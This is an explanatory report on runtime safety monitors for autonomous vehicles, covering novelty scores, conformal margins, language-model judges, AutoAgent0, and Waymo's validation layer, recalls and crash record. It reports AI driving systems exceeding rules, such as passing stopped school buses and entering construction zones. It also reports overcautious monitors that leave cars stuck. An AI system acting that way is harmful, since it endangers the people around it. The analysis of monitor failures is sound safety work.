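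A similar check can use the movements of road users instead of images. In *Forecasting the Past* (2026), the network's error scored 51.0% at distinguishing shifted data from familiar data, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. The error's gradient, which measures how strongly an example would change the network's weights in training, scored 70.9%.

### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

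Unfamiliar situations are not always more dangerous than familiar ones. A bus painted bright pink is no more dangerous than any other bus, while a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is a familiar event that can be deadly. The danger also depends on what the car does, since a mattress on the road is harmless if the car goes round it.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured how well novelty predicts mistakes. The study ran VAD, an end-to-end planner, on 5,119 moments from a public driving dataset. A plan failed if its trajectory was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit a road user whom the human's trajectory avoided. About 31% of the plans failed.

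They compared novelty with failure predictions from small networks trained on examples of the planner's successes and failures. Each number below is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Novelty of camera features | 0.50 |
| Novelty of features in a top-down view | 0.53 |
| Failure predictor using the planner's internal features | 0.84 |
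| Failure predictor using the car's motion, driving command and planned trajectory | 0.90 |

Novelty was almost useless as a warning of this planner's mistakes. But the test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, so few can have been very strange, and the result doesn't show how useful novelty would be in, for example, a first snowfall. Its usefulness also varies by task. For a network that draws lane maps, the best novelty score reached 0.73.

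The failure predictors look much better, but partly because they recognise difficult kinds of driving. For errors in the car's final direction, a predictor that received only the driving command, such as "turn left", scored 0.80, because such errors are common in turns. On sharp curves, every monitor performed about as well as guessing. When Advani and colleagues instead tested for plans that passed within a metre of another road user, a closer measure of danger, the scores fell to about 0.70.

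Failure predictors also need examples of failure in their training data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) used simulated vehicles because real driving data rarely contain enough safety violations. A failure predictor is also a trained network, so a new kind of scene may be missing from its training data as well as from the planner's.

### Conformal prediction and its assumption

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction can add one. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use it to decide how much room a car should leave around other road users. Take a network that forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds:

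1. Engineers collect K recorded cases that the network did not train on, and measure how far off each forecast was.
2. They choose the share of cases, δ, in which they will accept a larger error than the margin allows.
3. They sort the errors and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 cases and δ = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8 metres.
4. While driving, the car stays clear of everything within 0.8 metres of the forecast position.

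The next pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of being inside that circle, provided the new case resembles the recorded ones. Its error is then equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places before, between and after the 99 sorted errors, and 90 of those places are below the 90th error. This works for any network, but a bad one produces a large circle. Stricter guarantees need more data, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 recorded cases.

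The assumption, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the new case in with the recorded ones would not change the probabilities. A situation that is new to the car breaks this assumption.

Suppose 90% of the recorded cases came from ordinary streets, where the margin covers 95% of pedestrians, and 10% from streets near schools, where it covers only 45%. Average coverage is then 90%, which meets the target. If the car then does half its driving near schools, coverage falls to 70%, and the calculation does not show the drop. A car that stayed on ordinary streets would have 95% coverage. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls below its target when harder cases become more common and rises above it when easier ones do.

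Robust versions widen the margin by an amount that depends on the size of the change, but Rahaman and colleagues point out that this size can't be known without prior knowledge. Their solution assumes that the change depends on something the car can measure, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces artificial forecast errors for the measured value. In their simulations, a vehicle shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles that drifted sideways at different rates. The robust margins kept coverage at about 90%, including at rates missing from the generative model's training data. This helps with new values of a known factor, but not with a hanging cable, which a factor like traffic density doesn't describe.

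Driving can also break the assumption. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing the safety margins changes how the vehicles behave, so future errors may no longer resemble the recorded ones. For example, if a car gives pedestrians more room, some of them may step out in front of it.

### How many false alarms can a car tolerate?

A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so even rare false alarms add up:

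| False alarms per check | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 |

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, each car has a false alarm about every 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, has 3,600 a day.

Most alarms will also be false if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets a dangerous new situation once in 1,000 hours and the monitor detects 90% of such situations. Over those 1,000 hours, it raises 360 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones, so about one alarm in 400 is real.

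Conformal prediction can set a monitor's alarm threshold, but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 separate ordinary scenes. Consecutive video frames don't count as separate scenes because they are nearly identical. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't cover how many dangerous situations the monitor will detect.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row before the system responds. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tried this with one version of a monitor that compares a planner's words with its trajectory. False alarms fell from about 16 to 2, but correct detections also fell, from 22 to 15 out of 25. At ten checks a second, waiting for the second alarm adds a tenth of a second, far less than the one second that Uber's system waited in Tempe.

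### Does the trajectory match the stated reasoning?

Yu and colleagues built a monitor that works with vision-language-action models. A mismatch between a model's written explanation and its trajectory can be a useful warning even if the explanation doesn't determine the trajectory, because at least one of them must be wrong.

At each planning step, the monitor passes the explanation and the trajectory to a judge, in most versions a language model. The judge rates their agreement from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The two are hard to compare because the trajectory consists of coordinates, while the explanation refers to lanes. In one scene, the explanation was that the car would nudge left because of a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road bent right. Within its lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres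 right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore added the distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map, to the judge's input.

The test of the monitor used 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. People first judged whether each explanation could serve as a specification, and found that a third could not. Most of the unsuitable ones misdescribed the scene, for instance by saying a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 explanations of lane changes were sound.

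Of the 100 sound explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. The monitor, using the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, detected 21 of the 26 and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 that matched. Without the lane data, it detected 18 and raised 15 false alarms. A simpler program that matched phrases to movements detected 9 and raised 13 false alarms.

Mismatches are only a proxy for danger. People judged nine of the 100 trajectories unsafe, and this table shows how many of them each monitor flagged:

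| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | – |
| Reconstruction error, variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | – |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | – |
| Phrase matching | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Lane data, judge Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | – |
| Lane data, judge DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
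| Lane data, judge Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane data, judge Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

The monitors with lane data detected the most unsafe plans, although nine cases are too few for a precise comparison. The two plans they missed matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have passed them. These monitors flagged between 7 and 10 of another 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes.

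False alarms are the larger problem. Even with the best judge, the monitor flagged about a fifth of the safe plans. At ten plans a second, that would mean about 7,000 false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving might produce fewer, because the benchmark deliberately included varied scenes. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of writing text, is fast enough to check nearly every plan, but it flagged more safe plans than any other judge.

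Some of the errors came from reading the explanation too literally. One judge decided that a car had not stopped because it was still moving at 0.02 to 0.06 metres per second. Another error came from missing data. The explanation was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and the judge objected to a slight acceleration without a measurement of the gap.

People had also removed the unsound explanations before the test, and a moving car would have to do this by itself. The monitor ran only on recorded plans, so the study doesn't show whether acting on its alarms would prevent crashes.

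### AutoAgent0: reject the plan, then look for another

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026), a system from researchers at UCLA and three other American universities, checks whether a planned trajectory fits the scene, not how unusual the scene is. If the trajectory doesn't fit, the system tries to find a better one.

The driving network proposes trajectories. A separate detection system lists road users and obstacles, and fixed rules score each proposal against that list. If no proposal passes, a vision-language model receives camera images and chooses from a library of 15 manoeuvres, which includes waiting, creeping forward, reversing and using the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software turns the choice into several candidate trajectories, and the same rules check them. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and can choose again. If no trajectory has passed after three calls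 to the model, the car brakes.

The researchers measured success by completed routes and collisions. They used 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual events such as animals crossing the road. Adding the parts of the system one at a time to a driving network called SparseDriveV2 gave these results:

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
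| With rule checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With separate scene detection added | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres added | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checks prevented most collisions, but many cars then stopped and got no further. The recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but almost tripled the number of collisions, because moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. About 67% of recoveries led to at least five seconds of normal driving. When the simulator supplied a perfect description of the scene, the success rate rose to 90.3%, so misperception still caused many of the failures.

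The researchers also compared AutoAgent0 with six other monitors on 160 of the routes. The driving network alone succeeded on 63.8% of them and AutoAgent0 on 83.8%. Each of the six did worse than having no monitor at all:

| Monitor | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| RSS braking | 55.6% |
| Optimised speed on the planned path | 48.8% |
| Optimised speed and steering | 56.3% |
| Planner uncertainty | 46.3% |
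| AESOP, in which a language model chooses a response | 48.8% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 61.3% |

The uncertainty monitor slowed the car when the planner gave its best candidate trajectories similar scores for three updates in a row. In one run the scores stayed similar for fewer than three updates, so the monitor didn't slow the car, which hit a pedestrian.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives, because their corrections took effect only if they scored higher than the original plan under AutoAgent0's scoring rules. In one run, animals crossed the road and RSS's correction was to brake, but the original plan scored higher, so the car kept going and crashed. RSS as Mobileye designed it would have made that braking compulsory.

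In tight spaces, AutoAgent0 often found no manoeuvre that passed the checks, so the car avoided a collision but then stayed where it was. In one run with the small language model Qwen3.5-9B, it misjudged how a blocking vehicle was moving and which side had room, and the run ended with a collision and a timeout. The scoring rules can also accept a plan that leaves too little time before a collision with another vehicle if the plan does well on progress and lane keeping.

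The most serious limitation is that the simulator pauses while the language model works on a recovery. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore don't show that the system would protect anyone during the same delay on a real road.

### Language models as observers of odd scenes

A language model is trained on far more text and images than any driving dataset contains, so it might recognise that a cable hanging across a lane is a problem. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running one alongside the normal driving software. The model checks the scene once or twice a second and hands over to a fallback when it detects something wrong. They cut the response time of a 7-billion-parameter model roughly 50-fold, to about half a second.

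They did this partly by storing the model's weights with fewer digits. One such format reduced the share of odd scenes that the model detected to 10.6%. A monitor can therefore become fast but miss most odd scenes, and only a new test of its detection rate would reveal this.

In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) distinguish an odd scene from a bad response to it. Their model takes a video clip that stops before the outcome and outputs what the car should do. A fixed rule then compares this output with what the car did. In a test on 235 artificially generated clips, the method detected 77% of the inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of the appropriate ones. A model that classified the whole video in one step detected 54% and wrongly flagged 7%. Because the method relies on the car's actual movement,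 it can raise an alarm only after the car has begun to do the wrong thing.

A delay matters because the car keeps moving. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the very collision it is meant to prevent. At 50 km/h, the delays of these systems correspond to the following distances:

| Check | Typical delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
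| Reasoning monitor with Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
| Observer by Runwal and colleagues | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| Reasoning monitor with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 52 m |
| AutoAgent0's choice of recovery, with Claude Opus 5 | 4.7 s | 65 m |
| Reasoning monitor with Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 424 m |

A hazard may also appear just after the observer has begun a check, so that it isn't examined until the next one. If the observer starts one check a second, the total delay can reach 1.5 seconds, in which time the car travels 21 metres. That may be fast enough for a cable visible from 60 metres away, but not for a child who steps out 15 metres ahead.

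### What should the car do after an alarm?

Slowing down is the least disruptive response, since a false alarm delays the passengers by only a few seconds. It gives the slower monitors time to finish and shortens the stopping distance. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h.

The car's response can therefore depend on how strong the evidence is. When Yu and colleagues raised alarms only for the lowest agreement score, 77% to 88% of the alarms from the monitor with lane data were correct, but it detected only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. They consider this setting suitable for a disruptive response, such as a fallback manoeuvre. When they counted only the highest score as agreement, the monitor detected at least 88% of mismatches, but more than half of its alarms were false. They would use this setting only for a minor response,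 such as saving the plan for later review. Easing off the accelerator might also be minor enough.

If slowing down isn't enough, the car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to the safest state it can reach. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues list three in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*: stopping in the lane, moving to the emergency lane and stopping there, or driving slowly along the emergency lane to the nearest garage.

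Stopping in the lane is the simplest response, but it is dangerous on a motorway, and Guan and colleagues warn that an overcautious monitor can leave the car stuck. In AutoAgent0's test on 34 routes, there were no collisions with the strictest acceptance threshold, but 12 routes ended with the car stuck, compared with 2 at the normal threshold.

Pulling over clears the road, but it helps only if the car has correctly identified what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the company, its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the car drove on and dragged her about six metres.

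Pulling over was wrong because the woman was under the car, though it would be sensible after another vehicle had scraped the car's side. A more sensitive alarm would not have helped, because the software had already detected a collision. Nor would a proof that the car could reach the kerb without hitting another vehicle. A safer rule would keep the car still after any impact until the software has identified what the car hit, except in places such as railway crossings, where staying still is dangerous.

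A remote human could help establish that, but usually not within a second or two. The person has to receive the call, look at the images and understand the scene, and has only the data the car's sensors transmit. If no sensor shows the space under the car, the person may make the same mistake as the software. The workload depends on the false-alarm rate. If each of the fleet's 3,600 daily false alarms takes two minutes to resolve, operators will spend 120 hours a day on them. Operators who find that 399 out of 400 alarms are false may also stop looking carefully.

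Remote help works best when the car has already stopped in a safe place and the question is whether it should continue. The van with the hanging cable could be such a case, provided the car has stopped in front of the cable. A person looking at the camera image might recognise the cable at once and tell the car to wait.

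## How do today's driverless cars combine learning with checks, and is a separate checker needed?

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars that combine most of the measures described so far: a learned planner, three kinds of sensor, a checker, and people who can help remotely. Regulators have documented several of the cars' failures, so we can compare the design with what happened on the road.

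### Waymo's foundation model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes one large trained system, the Waymo Foundation Model. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, the lanes past a burning vehicle may be clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. A third part, the World Decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

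Information passes through the model as embeddings and structured outputs. Embeddings are lists of numbers that acquire their meaning in training, and engineers can't read them directly. Structured outputs describe objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that engineers can read and other software can check. Training adjusts the whole model at once, so the embeddings can carry details that nobody thought to list. The model is end-to-end by the definition that Guan and colleagues use, but Waymo rejects "pure" end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into steering commands and nothing separate checks the result.

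### A checker that is itself partly learned

Waymo's checker is its onboard validation layer. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, calls this layer a "separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every proposed trajectory. The layer compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. It uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

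In the Simplex architecture, the checker is small and conventional so that engineers can verify it. An AI-based checker gives up some of that advantage, but how much depends on how the work is divided between ordinary code and neural networks. Ordinary code can calculate whether a trajectory requires braking harder than 8 m/s² or runs through a box on the object list. If its rejections are final, engineers could prove that no accepted trajectory does either, assuming the list is right. Deciding whether an officer's wave overrides a stop sign takes interpretation, and a network that makes that judgement is about as hard to verify as the planner. The simpler proof also fails if a network can decide when the physical limits apply, and Waymo's description leaves open whether one can.

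It is also unclear how independent the layer is of the World Decoder. According to Waymo, the decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the trajectory. If the layer relies on those signals, one mistake in the decoder could both produce a bad trajectory and keep the layer from detecting it. The layer could still catch a trajectory that contradicts the decoder's predictions, but not one that follows from a wrong prediction.

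The same concern applies to Waymo's testing. Thirumalai writes that without a good Critic, the AI system that reviews Waymo's driving, the planner risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the planner, the Critic and the simulator from the same foundation model. The Critic can review a drive afterwards, when the outcome is known, which gives it some advantages. Still, the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that networks with a common origin will share some blind spots.

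### Other companies' designs

Mobileye also prefers a compound system, with separate parts for different jobs, such as its Primary, Guardian and Fallback. It compares this to ChatGPT, whose developers let it run long calculations as ordinary program code because it was unreliable at doing them itself. By the same logic, a car can use neural networks to find the vehicle ahead and a formula to calculate the safe distance. In late 2024, Mobileye judged designs by cost, modularity, how easily they spread to new places, and time between failures. It concluded that no company, itself included, had yet met all four criteria.

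NVIDIA (2026) presents Halos as a safety system of hardware, software, tools and models. It covers the computers that train a driving model and simulate traffic as well as the one in the car, so it is much broader than an onboard checker. Training and simulation tools can improve a planner, but they can't override it on the road.

At the other end of the range, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks. Tesla's system uses only cameras. The companies say such systems can reason much as people do. "End-to-end" describes only the route from sensors to steering, so a developer may also have added a speed limiter or a collision check.

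### When the checker is a person

Comparisons between these companies often mix Level 4 and Level 2 systems. A Level 4 system such as Waymo's handles all the driving within set areas or conditions and has to reach a safe stop by itself when something fails (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). A Level 2 system assists a human driver. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) wants companies that carry passengers in Level 2 cars to tell those passengers that the driver must monitor the car continuously and be ready to take over.

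The driver of a Level 2 car acts as a separate checker and fallback, and sees the road independently of the car's sensors. If the planner makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100, one uncorrected mistake remains per million miles. Without the driver, 100 times as many dangerous mistakes would go uncorrected, so a good record with supervision is weak evidence that the software can drive alone. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the route from driver assistance to full self-driving a "false summit", which Lambert reads as a criticism of Tesla.

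The distinction also weakens one of Mobileye's arguments. Mobileye cites data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance product, as a sign that pure end-to-end systems struggle with rare events. Those data may show that the product still needs its driver, but they don't show how the same network would perform with an automatic checker.

### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Thirumalai told Axios that even the best large AI models sometimes produce confident nonsense, and that a car can't discard a bad answer and try again. When a single network makes a bad decision, engineers also struggle to find out why. He says Waymo tried such systems and found that they "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate".

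Rare errors add up over many miles. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a planner that proposed one dangerous trajectory per million miles would propose about 104 a year. A checker that stopped 99% of them would let through about one a year. If a tenth of the errors also caused the checker to fail, and it stopped 99% of the rest, about 11 a year would get through.

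Axios reports Waymo's conclusion without any test results, so outsiders can't tell how far the pure systems fell short. It also points out that the standards Waymo recommends suit a company with a head start of more than 15 years.

The case for end-to-end driving is that hand-made interfaces discard information. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the structured picture misleadingly shows free lanes, and the warning has to come from the images. Thirumalai himself writes that it is better to learn what matters from data than to rely on "brittle human priors", and that Waymo's early collection of specialised modules became unmaintainable as it grew.

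Rules can also fail in situations their writers did not foresee. For example, a checker that forbids crossing a solid line will keep the car behind a stalled lorry even if the planner has learned how to pass it. Similarly, AutoAgent0's rule checks prevented most collisions but left many cars stuck.

In practice, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. Waymo trains its model as a whole, and an end-to-end developer can still check its network's output. Waymo's structured outputs give a checker a description of the road, but that description comes from the planner's own model. A network that outputs only steering commands doesn't provide one, so its checker would need separate perception, which would cost more but make the checker more independent.

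### Stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own, unusually specific explanation of the cause.

Waymo's software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features caused no known problems with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path while the bus's stop arm was still out.

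In these cases, perception had worked well enough for the car to stop or begin stopping. The fault was in the specification, which ranked the duty to clear the way above the duty to stay put. This old rule became dangerous when retraining changed the predictions it used as input. A proof that relies on a checker still holds for a new planner only if the checker doesn't depend on anything that changed.

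The missing requirement is easy to write down:

G( (stopped for a school bus ∧ (red lights flashing ∨ stop arm out)) ⇒ stay stopped )

The symbol ∨ means "or". A checker that enforced this rule would have rejected the decision to drive on if it had read the bus's signals correctly. In August 2026, Waymo described its validation layer as checking traffic laws, but the recall report does not mention the layer. The layer may not have covered this law in 2025, or it may have used the same faulty prediction.

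Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus. According to the NTSB, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

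The most direct failure was in the human fallback, but the car's perception had left it uncertain, and the system let it proceed after one wrong answer from a person. A more cautious design would have kept the car still until its own cameras no longer showed a stop arm, or asked a second person. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

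In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing it. The rate may not have risen, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and almost a year had passed since. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. It also notes that Waymo reports no citations since March, although a car can pass a bus without getting one. The correction did not end the problem, and the causes of the later incidents remain unresolved.

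### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars have a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new.

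Waymo's filing and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted with the city's emergency services, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and answers slow down |
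| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way, arriving 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about automated cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. The city identified 42 incidents, compared with six the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent much of the call time on hold. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

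For the cars stuck at dark signals, perception and the traffic rule mostly worked. The fallback failed because it depended on an assistant being free soon, and one power cut made hundreds of cars need help at once. This is a common-cause failure across a fleet instead of within a car. For example, 40 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 80 requests a minute. If 100 arrive each minute, 1,200 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last one waits 15 minutes.

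A trajectory checker would not have helped, because a stationary car breaks no physical limit and hits nobody. The harm came from many cars standing still at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving them in a particular order, which software that treats each car separately cannot plan.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, though a region marked wrongly would affect every car in it. Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the critique of RSS, wants regulators to go further, calling in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) for "some sort of proof" that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. San Francisco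 made the more practical request for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

### Flood water, traffic cones and a child

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the field for the cause blank. Perception had detected a possible danger, so the failure was probably in how the car used that information. The planner may have classified the water as passable, or the specification may have allowed the car to continue despite the uncertainty. Either way, the car should have stopped if the uncertainty remained. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This shrinks the operational design domain but doesn't correct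 the decision to keep going.

The next recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned roadworks. On six occasions in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first would be a planning or specification error like the one with the buses, and the second a perception error, but the wording leaves open which mattered more. Waymo's remedy addresses both, and makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone.

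In the third case, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports preliminary findings that the car detected the child and braked heavily, with no evidence of speeding. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opened a separate investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that children were arriving at school. If perception and braking worked as the preliminary findings suggest, the dispute is about the specification. Under RSS, the answer would depend on how fast the car should have assumed a hidden child could run, and nobody has derived that number.

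### Would a separate checker have caught these?

A checker that tests only for collisions would probably have accepted most of these decisions. The lane past a school bus can be empty, a gap between cones can be wide enough for a car, and a stopped taxi is not about to hit anything. A checker for traffic law could have stopped the cars at the buses and the cones, but only if it recognised the stop arm or closed lane that the planner's software did not act on.

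Collision checks can still be useful, because recall reports describe only the times a system failed. A dangerous trajectory that the validation layer rejected would not appear in them. Outsiders could measure the layer's value only if Waymo published how often the layer intervenes and how many of those interventions prevented a crash.

End-to-end developers can fairly point out that written priorities and procedures contributed to the school bus and power cut failures. A network trained on good driving might never have learned to move out of the way of a bus with its stop arm extended. But it would need examples of good driving, and recorded traffic contains many bad ones. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and only one was Waymo's. School Bus Fleet reports that the city's school district has counted thousands of such violations in a school year, the vast majority by human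 drivers.

The explicit feature for priority vehicles also made the problem easier for Waymo's engineers to locate. They identified the conflict in October and began installing a correction on 5 November. They could have retrained a pure network on more school buses, but they would have had less evidence of why it drove on. Further incidents still occurred after they had found this one cause.

These events can't be used to compare the two designs, because every automated car in them was Waymo's. The case for a separate checker is strongest for collisions, where the requirement is fairly simple and a second set of sensors can supply the evidence. Whether a car strictly needs one depends on how often its planner would make a dangerous mistake without it. Developers would have to measure that with no human driver or validation layer correcting the planner, which they can do in simulation but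 can hardly risk in traffic.

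## What evidence takes the place of proof when a driverless car is approved?

Nobody has proved that a driverless taxi will drive safely through a city, but companies and regulators still have to decide whether it may carry passengers. The most direct evidence is a record without serious crashes, which has to be very long because fatal crashes are rare.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car has r fatal crashes per mile on average. The chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, its maker can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below

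3 / n

American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. If each fatal crash kills one person, showing that a car does no worse takes 3 / 0.000000012, or 250 million miles, without a fatal crash. Any fatal crash along the way raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 250 million |
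| 1 | 4.7 / n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 525 million |

A safe car can easily miss the target of 250 million miles without a fatal crash. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has only a 5% chance of reaching it, and even a car five times as safe has only a 55% chance. Showing that a car is ten times as safe would take at least 2.5 billion miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company acknowledges this is still too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. It therefore counts deaths together with serious injuries, which are more common.

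### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
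| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals come from a standard calculation that treats the human crash rates as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo's figures imply only three such crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58.

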